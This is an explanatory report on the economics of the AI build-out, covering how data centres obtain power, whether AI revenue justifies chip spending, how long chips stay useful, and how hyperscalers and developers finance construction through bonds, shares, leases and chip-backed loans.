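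Running a data centre on its own solar farm is possible but takes a lot of equipment. In a sunny place, panels produce about 20% of their maximum output on average, so a steady supply of 1 GW needs about 5 GW of panels. It also needs roughly 18 gigawatt-hours of batteries to last from late afternoon to the next morning. At assumed installed prices of $1 per watt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the total is $8.6 billion, a little over a fifth of the cost of a 1 GW AI data centre.

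Many developers would accept the cost, but a day or two of thick cloud would drain the batteries, and the site would then have to slow down or use backup generators. Solar also needs a lot of land. *Casey Handmer*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with an advocate of solar-powered data centres, discusses sites of 50,000 acres, or about 200 square kilometres. Few places that size are close to a city, and Crosier and colleagues note that local opposition and permits can delay renewable projects for years. Solar probably works better for saving gas at a site that also has turbines.

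Google is exploring data centres in orbit, where solar panels would need no land or grid connection. So far this is a research project, with no evidence that such a data centre would be affordable or reliable at a useful size.

Nuclear plants produce steady power, but most of the nuclear deals technology companies have announced will add little electricity before 2030. The quickest option is to buy from a plant that is already running. In 2025, for example, Meta agreed to buy the output of the 1.1 GW Clinton plant in Illinois for 20 years from mid-2027. Such a contract may keep an old plant open, but otherwise it adds no electricity, and other customers have to find other power to replace what the data centre uses.

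Restarting a closed reactor adds supply, and the site still has much of its grid equipment. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, that closed in 2019. It will restart in 2027 at the earliest, according to OraCore's *AI’s real bottleneck is power, not chips*. Very few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

The largest figures are for small modular reactors, a new type that manufacturers hope to build mostly in factories. By April 2026, data-centre operators had conditional agreements to buy power from 45 GW of these reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024. The agreements commit the buyer only if the project meets agreed terms, and none of the reactors is running yet. Google expects its first, from the developer Kairos, in 2030, and first-of-a-kind reactors have often run late and over budget. A data centre due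 in 2028 therefore needs another source of power.

### Flexible demand

A data centre could also connect sooner if it agreed to use less power when the grid is under strain. Norris and colleagues, a team at Duke University, estimated how much new load the American grid could take on these terms without new power plants. They used hourly demand from 22 balancing authorities, the organisations that keep supply and demand matched in each area, which together serve 95% of the country's peak demand. They added a constant load to every hour and cut it back whenever the total would have exceeded the seasonal peak that planners already prepare for:

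share curtailed = energy above the planned peak / (new load × 8,760 hours)

Suppose a grid can serve 100 GW and gains data centres that use 10 GW. They run normally whenever other demand is below 90 GW. If other demand reaches 94 GW, they have to cut their use by 4 GW, or 40%, and if it reaches 100 GW, they have to stop drawing from the grid.

The team increased the new load in each area until curtailment reached a set share of that load's maximum annual energy. With a limit of 0.25%, the country could add 76 GW, equal to 10% of its current peak demand. With a limit of 1%, it could add 126 GW. At the 0.25% limit, the average curtailment lasts 1.7 hours, and the data centres keep at least half of their power in nearly 90% of the affected hours.

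This appeals to developers because 0.25% of a year is only 22 hours. A data centre that shuts down completely for that long loses less computing than one that opens a day late.

The 76 GW figure from Norris and colleagues is a first estimate of how much generation is available, and it does not show that any particular site could connect. It leaves out transmission limits, which are often why data centres have to wait to connect, and the time that power plants need to start and change output.

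Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026), two of whom work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), tested the idea with a more detailed model in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*. The model divides the country into 16 regions and calculates how power plants, storage and the lines between regions operate in each hour. It keeps power plant capacity at its 2024 level and places new data centres where they need the least curtailment. They got almost the same annual energy figures as the Duke team, and also looked at how deep the cuts would be.

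| New load | Energy curtailed | Average hours with cuts | Regions with at least one cut deeper than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | under 0.1% | 2 a year | 7 of 16 |
| 50 GW | under 0.1% | 16 a year | 14 of 16 |
| 100 GW | 0.5% | 146 a year | 15 of 16 |
| 150 GW | 1.5% | 459 a year | 15 of 16 |

The deep cuts are consistent with the Duke result, because most cuts are shallow and extreme ones are needed for only a few hours a year. But a utility has to plan for those hours. If it needs a data centre to cut its grid power to almost zero, even for only two hours a year, a site that can cut by 25% is of limited use. The site would have to shut down or have enough generators or batteries to replace nearly its whole grid supply.

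Location matters just as much. Using a forecast of 49 GW of new data-centre load by 2030, Johnson and colleagues compared their ideal placement with the locations developers have announced. No region had to curtail more than 0.1% of the new load's energy under the ideal placement, but six did with the announced locations. The South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, would receive about 13 GW instead of less than 4 GW, and its data centres would face cuts in more than 550 hours a year. Even these results are optimistic, because the model omits bottlenecks within each region.

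Flexibility can help with local bottlenecks too. *Shift or curtail?* (2026) describes a simulation of a 2 GW data centre on an artificial grid modelled on Texas. In the simulation, flexible operation shortened the connection time from years to months. A real utility would first need to trust the data centre to reduce its load when asked.

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the first field trial of this kind, held at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. The researchers used software from the start-up Emerald AI to control 256 Nvidia A100 chips running a mixture of training, fine-tuning and inference. They labelled each job by whether it could slow down by up to 10%, 25% or 50% over several hours, or not at all. The software then limited the chips' power, paused jobs or gave them fewer chips. On two days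 of the trial, it lowered the cluster's power over 15 minutes, then kept it 25% lower for three hours during the local peak in electricity demand. Across all 33 experiments, every job stayed within its permitted slowdown.

The trial is weak evidence of how a whole site would perform, because its 256 A100s draw about 100 kW at full power, less than one modern AI rack. The researchers measured power at the chips, not the drop in the building's total use. They had tested each job in advance, which a cloud provider often cannot do with its customers' work, and they did not slow the jobs that had to run at full speed. Most of the team worked for Emerald AI, which sells the software.

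*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial in London that dealt with some of these weaknesses. It used 96 newer chips drawing 130 kW, and the software had no advance information about which jobs would arrive. Over five days, the British grid company National Grid and EPRI sent 22 requests, some without warning. The cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds in one test, and sustained cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours in others. As before, the trial used jobs that could be delayed.

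For services that cannot wait, the same team moved 10% of a cluster's live inference traffic from Virginia to Illinois during a winter peak. This eases the load in Virginia if Illinois has spare power and chips at the time.

None of these trials came close to the 90% cuts in Johnson and colleagues' model. Most data centres have diesel generators that could cover a few hours, but air-quality rules often restrict their use outside emergencies. Batteries or gas engines would be cleaner, but they are expensive, some are scarce, and the owner would use them for only a few hours a year.

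Companies and grid operators are nevertheless moving ahead. In September 2026, Google, Nvidia, Emerald AI and others founded an alliance to seek faster connections for flexible data centres. The alliance estimates that the American grid has about 100 GW of available capacity. Johnson and colleagues think that about half of that is practical to use, and less given the locations developers have chosen. PJM has introduced a scheme that lets large customers connect before it finishes grid upgrades if they accept cuts to their power.

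### Whether power is the main limit

Many people in the industry have argued that electricity will hold AI back. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity, though it takes this as a premise. Anthropic estimated in July 2025 that AI in the United States would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and expected supplying it to be a significant challenge. AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

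Epoch AI has become less worried about power. Its 2024 analysis, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, concluded that power would probably be the first limit on larger training runs, ahead of chip manufacturing. In December 2025 it published an article arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

The argument for this second view is that electricity is a small share of a data centre's total cost. An owner can therefore afford options that would be too expensive for most other businesses, such as spare turbines, oversized solar farms and batteries that it rarely uses.

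This argument is convincing for a single company but weaker for the industry. A company that outbids a rival for a turbine gets power sooner, but the rival waits longer. Total supply grows only when manufacturers add factories and utilities add lines, and both have reason to be cautious. In a model by Crosier and colleagues, each new power plant an investor builds lowers the price its other plants earn, so the investor may stop building while demand is still rising. In July 2026, PJM's auction for future capacity attracted only about 525 MW of new supply for a year whose demand forecast PJM had raised by 2 GW.

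Technology companies can avoid part of that problem. They want the electricity for their own use, so a fall in its market price does not harm them, and they can sign long contracts that remove the risk for a plant's builder. But they cannot make a turbine factory open sooner, and they still need permits.

So far, waits for power have delayed individual sites, but total capacity has still grown rapidly. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings close to power. In 2026 Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had finished data-centre tents whose power plants were not yet ready. Yet the largest sites have kept setting records for power capacity, and developers worldwide have built faster than many sceptics expected.

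Delays will probably remain common. Kathryn Burke of the insurance broker Marsh told Osmonbekov that 50% to 60% of data-centre projects would miss the one- to two-year schedule their owners hope for. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects only 50% to 60% of planned capacity to come online. It also lists shortages of skilled workers and local opposition among the causes, so better access to power would not prevent every delay.

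These delays reduce the world's supply of compute less if the chips can be used elsewhere. SemiAnalysis expects memory and processor dies to be scarce in 2027 and 2028, and while they are, chips meant for a late site may run in another building instead. If chip production then catches up, power could become the main limit again before most of the turbines ordered today arrive. Even at the top of the IEA's range for 2030, onsite gas alone could not supply the 50 GW that Anthropic expects American AI to need, so most of the power would still have to come through the grid.

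## From January 2025: whether demand and revenue justify the spending

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares closed 16.86% lower, cutting its market value by $589 billion. No company had ever lost so much in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Investors were reacting to a new model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which came close to the best American models and had apparently cost very little to train. If good models could be trained that cheaply, the hyperscalers might be buying far more chips than AI would need. Fortune (2025) reported that Broadcom also fell by more than 19%, TSMC by more than 15% and ASML by nearly 8%.

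### What DeepSeek's training cost left out

The best-known evidence of low cost was a figure in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published a month earlier. DeepSeek had trained V3, the model on which it built its January release, with 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia made for China. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

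About 96% of those hours went into pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. The cost figure covers only the final training run and, DeepSeek states, excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out staff, the extra training that taught the January model to reason step by step, and the purchase of the chips. Buying 2,048 chips would cost $51–61 million at $25,000 to $30,000 each, roughly the price of other Nvidia chips of that generation.

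*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly published American model, illustrates the work that such figures omit. The model's developers needed 56 days on 1,024 H100s even after settling on their method. At one late stage they tried four settings in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That comparison used about 37,000 GPU-hours, seven times as many as DeepSeek reported for all of V3's post-training.

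The 2.788 million hours are still believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas for training computation to V3's design and gets 2.5 million. V3 takes little computation to train for its size because only part of the model processes each piece of text. DeepSeek had made a real advance in efficiency. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed no better.

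But making Llama's final training run ten times cheaper would have saved Meta little compared with its capital spending. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost $62 million, while Meta's capital spending in 2024 was $39 billion. The fall in Nvidia's shares makes sense only if investors expected similar savings in everything else AI chips do, especially answering users' requests.

DeepSeek behaved as though it needed many chips. Its chief executive had said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", rather than money. The company now plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at one site, mainly for inference.

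### Cheaper AI and the demand for compute

DeepSeek's efficiency led some people to expect that companies would buy fewer chips, because each task would need less compute. Others expected lower prices to attract so much new use that total demand would rise. This second outcome is called Jevons' paradox, after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

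Which happens depends on how strongly use responds to price. If the cost of a task falls by a factor of k, and ε is the price elasticity of demand (the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%), total spending changes by a factor of

k^(ε − 1)

Efficiency reduces spending when the elasticity of demand is below 1 and increases it when the elasticity is above 1. If the cost of a task falls tenfold, for example, an elasticity of 0.7 means that use rises fivefold and spending halves, while an elasticity of 1.3 means that use rises 20-fold and spending doubles.

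Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues argue in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) that demand for AI will stay elastic. Demand for earlier kinds of computing eventually reached a limit, since people can watch only so much video. From 2010 to 2018 the world's data centres did 550% more computing and used only about 6% more electricity. They see no such limit for reasoning models, because more compute keeps producing better answers. This is persuasive about how much compute developers could use, but less so about what they can sell, which depends on whether customers think better answers are worth the price.

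Spending has so far matched the second group's prediction. The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend almost three times as much in 2026 as they did in 2024. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, nearly as much as in the whole fiscal year that ended just before the crash.

Spending alone is weak evidence of demand, because companies can overbuild. Chip rental prices are a better test, because idle chips would push them down. Those prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

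Token use also suggests that demand is outgrowing capacity. Developers measure a model's work by the number of tokens it processes, which are fragments of text, often parts of words. Two researchers at Epoch AI estimate that the world's capacity to serve tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. They warn that the two figures are hard to compare. Use cannot outgrow capacity for long, so if both estimates are right, developers must take chips from other work, ration their services or charge more.

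The prediction that efficiency would shrink the market has therefore been wrong so far. It is harder to show that efficiency caused the growth. Models became much better over the same period, particularly at writing software, and better models would have attracted customers even at unchanged prices. The hyperscalers were also competing with each other. Demand grew faster than efficiency, but these figures aren't enough to work out how strongly demand responds to price.

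### The $600 billion calculation

Strong demand for chips does not mean that the chips will pay for themselves. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, raised this problem in September 2023 in *AI’s $200B Question*. He updated his answer in June 2024, in Sequoia's *AI’s $600B Question*. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take Nvidia's expected yearly sales, about $150 billion in the 2024 version.
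2. Double them, because GPUs make up about half the cost of owning and running a data centre. This gives $300 billion.
3. Double the result again, so that the businesses renting the chips can earn a gross margin of 50%. This gives $600 billion.

Cahn generously assumed AI revenue of $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, and $5 billion each for six other companies. He still found a shortfall of about $500 billion. OpenAI, by far the largest seller of AI at the time, had revenue of $3.4 billion.

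The calculation started from a forecast of Nvidia's annual rate of sales. Nvidia's actual data-centre revenue in the fiscal year to January 2025 was about $115 billion, and the same calculation would have given about $460 billion. Nvidia's sales also exclude the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so they increasingly understate the industry's costs.

Doubling for the rest of the data centre is reasonable. Computing hardware of all kinds makes up about 68% of the capital cost in Epoch AI's estimates, which would imply a multiplier of 1.5 if Nvidia supplied all of it. Bernstein puts GPUs alone at 39%, which would imply 2.6. Nvidia sells networking equipment as well as GPUs, so the right multiplier is between the two.

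The margin is more debatable. A business that rents chips needs a margin to pay its staff and develop its product. The cloud company that owns the chips also wants a profit, and Cahn makes no separate allowance for that. Google and Meta use many of their chips themselves to improve search results and advertising, so they can benefit without selling any AI, and the extra income appears in their accounts as advertising revenue.

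Recent figures show that margins vary widely between the two leading developers. Anthropic reportedly spent about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) puts the company's revenue for that quarter at more than $11.5 billion, so compute took about half of it, the share Cahn had assumed. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, as much as its annualised revenue.

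Repeating the calculation with Nvidia's latest quarter gives a much larger number:

$107.6 billion × 4 quarters × 2 × 2 ≈ $1.7 trillion

Starting from capital expenditure instead gives a similar result. In May, Epoch AI expected the industry's AI capex to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026. Doubling that to allow for customers' margins gives about $2 trillion a year.

The $1.7 trillion is the revenue that one year's purchases must bring in over their working life, not what AI has to earn this year. The revenue needed in any single year depends on all the chips in service and how long they last. Nvidia's data-centre revenue from February 2022 to October 2026 was $644 billion. Multiplying that by four gives about $2.6 trillion of revenue required over the life of the equipment.

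| Assumed working life | Revenue needed per year now |
|---|---|
| Three years | at least $775 billion |
| Five years | $515 billion |
| Six years | $430 billion |

The three-year row counts only sales since late January 2024, because older chips would have reached the end of their lives. These figures spread the revenue evenly and ignore interest. Half of each amount would cover costs but leave customers no margin. The required revenue will keep rising even if purchases stop growing, because companies will add more chips each year than they retire. If purchases stay at today's rate, it would eventually reach the full $1.7 trillion a year.

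### What AI earns

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. It had hardly changed in two months and was about 20% below the company's target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic reported annualised revenue of about $81 billion as of the end of October (*Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, EconoTimes, 2026).

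Annualised revenue, or the run rate, extends a short period's sales over a full year. For a fast-growing company, it can far exceed the revenue collected so far. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). That is about $67 billion annualised, but its revenue for the first nine months of the year was only about $33 billion.

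Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners in its revenue figure and OpenAI does not, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Investors had scaled up OpenAI's figure to make the two comparable, which produced the $70 billion that circulated in September, so the later figure of $50 billion does not mean that OpenAI lost $20 billion of business. The $50 billion is also partly a forecast, because OpenAI adds projected usage to its subscription income, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

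OpenAI's flat revenue looks more like a loss of customers to rivals than a limit on demand for AI. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $65 billion to $81 billion between August and the end of October, and Google's newest model was also gaining users. But two months is too short a period to be sure. Anthropic warned in a filing that its growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026).

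The cloud businesses are larger. In the quarter to September 2026, Microsoft's Azure revenue rose 48% from a year earlier to $33.2 billion (Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026)). Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion, and its operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion (Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026)). Both revenue figures include ordinary computing and storage as well as AI.

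Adding these figures to the developers' revenue would count some money twice. Suppose a law firm pays an AI developer $100, and the developer pays a cloud company $60 to run the model. The developer and the cloud company together report $160 of revenue, but only $100 came from outside the industry. If the developer instead spends $130 on compute and borrows the extra $30, then $30 of the cloud company's revenue came from lenders.

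Microsoft recently received about $10 billion from OpenAI in one quarter. If nearly all of that was for computing, OpenAI accounts for about 30% of Azure's revenue.

A safer method is to count only what final customers pay. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $131 billion a year at their latest rates. Microsoft's Copilot had 30 million paid seats in mid-2026, which would bring in up to $10.8 billion a year at the original business price of $30 a month. The total is roughly $140 billion, compared with the $515 billion needed if chips last five years. It excludes the extra advertising revenue at Google and Meta and most of what businesses spend on AI through cloud companies, because the companies don't publish those figures.

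The two developers also do not have to pay for all the chips. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. It expected their compute to grow about fourfold in 2026 and the world's to triple, which would raise their share to 20–27%. The same share of $515 billion is $103–137 billion, a range that includes their combined revenue of $131 billion.

This is much more reassuring than comparing $131 billion with $1.7 trillion, but it is only a rough check. Anthropic relies heavily on Google's and Amazon's chips, whose cost the calculation omits, and OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to Landymore. The comparison also leaves out the other three quarters of the world's AI compute, whose returns outsiders mostly cannot see.

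Revenue has grown faster than the amount needed to justify the spending. By Cahn's method, that amount has almost tripled since June 2024, while OpenAI's revenue has grown about 15-fold. The gap in dollars has still widened because revenue started so low.

### Contracts and the companies behind them

Cloud companies often answer doubts about revenue by pointing to their backlogs, the future revenue in contracts that customers have already signed. A company's backlog is usually close to its remaining performance obligation, the formal accounting measure. Sean (2026), in *Revenue Backlog vs RPO*, gives the example of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and reported a backlog of $132.5 billion and a remaining performance obligation of $132.3 billion on the same date.

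Microsoft's backlog from business customers rose from $392 billion in September 2025 to $677 billion a year later, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*. Google Cloud's backlog rose from $155 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (S&P Global's *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025)) to more than $500 billion by July 2026 (东方财富网's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价？* (2026)).

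Much of this depends on two customers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists signed contracts for AI computing and attributes $730 billion to OpenAI and $672 billion to Anthropic. Microsoft is third, with $71 billion. The totals are face values and include maximum amounts that customers may never spend.

OpenAI has committed $250 billion to Microsoft and Anthropic at least $44.9 billion, which together equal about 44% of the $677 billion, although OpenAI has already used some of its commitment. Oracle depends even more on OpenAI, whose contract accounted for about $300 billion, or two thirds, of Oracle's $455 billion in contracted revenue in September 2025. S&P Global puts OpenAI's commitment to Oracle at $60 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI's current annualised revenue.

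A signed contract is good evidence that a developer expects to need the computing, but weaker evidence that it will be able to pay. Anthropic can't cancel about $442 billion of its contracts unless the supplier breaks the agreement, according to AIStockWire. The terms of most of OpenAI's contracts are not public. Anthropic's filing puts its purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, more than AIStockWire's total, and the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. This averages more than $100 billion a year, so Anthropic needs to increase its revenue well beyond the present $81 billion a year or raise money from investors.

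If either developer fell short, suppliers would lose revenue they had expected from data centres they had already built. They could rent the chips to others, but only at the market price at the time.

### How long chips stay useful

That price also affects how long a chip is worth running. Suppose a company buys $60 billion of AI chips and depreciates them in equal yearly amounts. The chips earn $18 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs.

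| | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation per year | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Profit or loss per year | −$2 billion | +$8 billion |
| Total over the chips' life | −$6 billion | +$48 billion |

If the company assumes the chips will last six years but has to scrap them after three, it will report a profit of $8 billion in each of the first three years and then write off $30 billion, which is still a total loss of $6 billion. Whether the company loses money depends on how long the chips actually last, and the accounting assumption only affects when it reports the loss.

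A chip can also keep working but earn less each year. Cahn argues that this is the more likely problem, because Nvidia keeps selling better chips and customers can easily switch between suppliers of computing. In 2024 he expected Nvidia's next chip to have 2.5 times the performance of the H100 and cost 25% more, which is twice the performance per dollar. Owners of older chips would then have to cut their prices, as airlines do when there are too many seats.

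Epoch AI finds that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If the $18 billion in the example were divided by 1.3 each year to match, the chips would earn about $62 billion over six years. The owner would barely recover the purchase price, even if every chip lasted the full six years.

Owners who expect their chips to have long useful lives can cite this year's rise in rental prices. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which opened in 2024, and part of the newer Colossus 2. That may be well above the normal price. Alphabet writes off its servers over six years, and Google Cloud's profit margin rose from about 24% to 36% over the past year. However, depreciation had already begun to reduce margins at some cloud companies in 2025.

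Low running costs are another reason to keep old chips. In Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW site, electricity costs about 13 cents an hour per GPU. An owner who has already paid for the chip can therefore rent it out at a small fraction of its original price and still make money.

The argument is weaker where power is scarce, because an old chip takes up power that a new one could use to do more work. If computing per watt keeps improving by about 40% a year, as it has at the largest sites, new chips will do almost four times as much work as four-year-old ones with the same electricity. An owner whose grid connection is full might replace working chips for that reason alone.

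The revenue a data centre needs depends heavily on how long its computing equipment is assumed to last. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of the 1 GW site at about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven. To cover those costs with all of its roughly 526,000 GPUs in use every hour of the year, the owner would have to charge $2.82 per GPU-hour with a three-year life and $1.52 with a seven-year life, and more if any GPUs sat idle.

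The evidence so far suggests that the first large wave of AI chips will stay useful for more than three years. The chips Nvidia sold in late 2023 are reaching that age now, and rental prices have risen this year. But a shortage raises the value of old equipment, and the current one may not last. Nobody will know until 2029 whether those chips will last the six years that companies assumed, and by then the companies will have bought several more generations on the same assumption.

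## From mid-2025: paying with debt, leases and new shares

For most of the boom, the largest technology companies paid for chips and data centres with cash from their existing businesses. In their 2024 fiscal years, the increase in debt at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle equalled 9% of their capex. Over the 12 months to mid-2026, it equalled 32%, and their total debt reached about $700 billion, according to FactSet (2026).

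### When spending overtook cash flow

The companies' cash flow kept growing, but their spending grew much faster. Epoch AI fitted trends to the quarterly reports of these five companies from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow grew by about 23% a year, while cash capex grew by about 70%. If capex starts at a fraction s of cash flow, the two are equal after t years, where

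s × 1.70^t = 1.23^t, so t = ln(1/s) / ln(1.70/1.23)

A company that spends 85% of its cash flow on capex would be spending all of it in about half a year, and one that spends half would reach that point in a little over two years.

Epoch AI's two trends crossed around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend at different dates put the crossing anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter, and adjusting for seasonal swings delayed it by about a quarter.

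The forecast was accurate. In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capex and had operating cash flow of $542.9 billion, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). This was the first time capex had exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. Free cash flow was therefore −$14 billion, down from $143.5 billion a year earlier.

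The deficit came late in the period. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft alone had a combined deficit of $26.1 billion in the third quarter. That is more than the five companies' deficit for all nine months, so they must still have had a surplus in the first half of the year. (Oracle's free cash flow is negative, so it cannot explain the difference.)

Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate. The table compares them with third-quarter results, which come mainly from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026).

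| Company | Crossing date on Epoch AI's trend | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative earlier than the trend implied, though Alphabet's result included unusual items. It paid a European Union fine of $5.2 billion and put $3.2 billion into inventory, which Rijo links to the company's new business of selling complete TPU systems. Without those two payments, Alphabet's free cash flow would have been about −$0.7 billion.

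The companies first responded by cutting share buybacks. The five spent $13.6 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, down from $81.8 billion a year earlier. This freed $68 billion, but they have few buybacks left to cut.

### Bonds and new shares

Bonds are the simplest way to raise the rest. On 29 October 2026 Microsoft sold $25 billion of them, its first bond sale in US dollars since 2017. Microsoft has to pay the interest and repay the money on fixed dates, whatever its data centres earn, so its shareholders bear the loss if demand for AI falls. The bondholders lose only if Microsoft cannot pay, or if they sell early after other investors begin to doubt that it can. Both risks are remote for a company whose operating cash flow was $58 billion in a single quarter.

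Investors are still buying these bonds, but demand has weakened a little. FactSet reported in July that orders for a recent $25 billion Amazon bond were 2.5 times the amount on offer, down from 3.2 times for Amazon's previous sale in March.

In June 2026 Alphabet announced that it would also sell $80 billion of shares. A day later it raised the amount to $84.75 billion, the largest share sale ever by a company already on the stock market. Only $44.75 billion was for general purposes such as AI capex, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. The other $40 billion is a programme of gradual sales, mainly to cover the tax due when employees receive shares as part of their pay. Alphabet would otherwise have paid this tax from its own cash, so the programme helps to fund data centres only indirectly.

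Alphabet never has to repay this money, and no shareholder can force it into bankruptcy. Each existing share now gives its owner a smaller part of any future profit, but the effect is small so far because the whole programme equals about 2.4% of Alphabet's market value at the end of October. If demand for AI falls, old and new shareholders lose in proportion to what they own.

### Joint ventures and leases

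Meta is financing Hyperion, its large data centre project in Louisiana, through a joint venture set up in October 2025. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns 20%. The venture borrows most of the construction money, owns the site, and will lease it to Meta. Meta has a similar arrangement in Texas. According to Platformonomics, the two projects should cost $41 billion, of which Meta is to invest about $8 billion. Meta will start paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029.

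The venture's debt stays off Meta's balance sheet because Meta does not control the venture. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a short analysis from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, calls this "shadow borrowing". Meta pays rent for years instead of a large sum upfront, which has much the same economic effect as repaying a loan.

Meta's first lease at Hyperion lasts only four years, with options to extend. Lenders would be unlikely to finance a building for decades on a four-year lease, so Meta also gave a residual-value guarantee, a promise to pay the difference if it leaves and the site is worth less than a guaranteed value. For example, if the guaranteed value at that point were $20 billion and the site were worth $12 billion, Meta would pay $8 billion. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), citing Fortune, puts the guarantee at $28 billion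 and notes that Meta records no liability for it.

Meta has gained flexibility, but it has passed on much less of the risk than its 20% stake suggests. If demand fell, Meta would lose first, either by paying rent for computing it did not need or by leaving and paying under the guarantee. The guarantee is capped, so a very large fall in the site's value would also hurt the venture's owners, and then its lenders.

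Ordinary long leases also stay off the balance sheet at first. Under accounting rules, a company records a lease as a liability when it gains use of the building, often years after signing. Suppose a company signs a 15-year lease in 2026, at $1 billion a year, for a data centre that opens in 2028. Until the centre opens, the $15 billion commitment appears only in the notes to the company's accounts. In 2028 the company records a liability of about $9.7 billion, the present value of the 15 payments at an interest rate of 6%.

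FactSet estimates that the five companies have about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that are not yet on their balance sheets, more than their total debt. At the end of September, Alphabet had $152 billion of obligations, including leases that had not yet begun, in addition to its $924 billion of purchase commitments.

A tenant that signs a long lease carries most of the risk of weak demand, since it owes the rent even if the building is half empty. The landlord and its lenders lose money if the tenant goes bankrupt, or if the lease ends before the rent has paid for the building and no other tenant wants it.

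### Loans against chips

Developers such as Anthropic have less cash than the hyperscalers and no long record of profits, so lenders want security. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors led by Apollo-managed funds agreed to lend $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems.

The money goes to a company created for the deal, AI XPV Platform, which buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans, and if Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can claim the racks. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the amount lent never far exceeds the value of the equipment that secures it.

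Broadcom, which earns money from each TPU, guarantees most of the debt. The lenders are in three groups, and the B group is repaid last.

| Group | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

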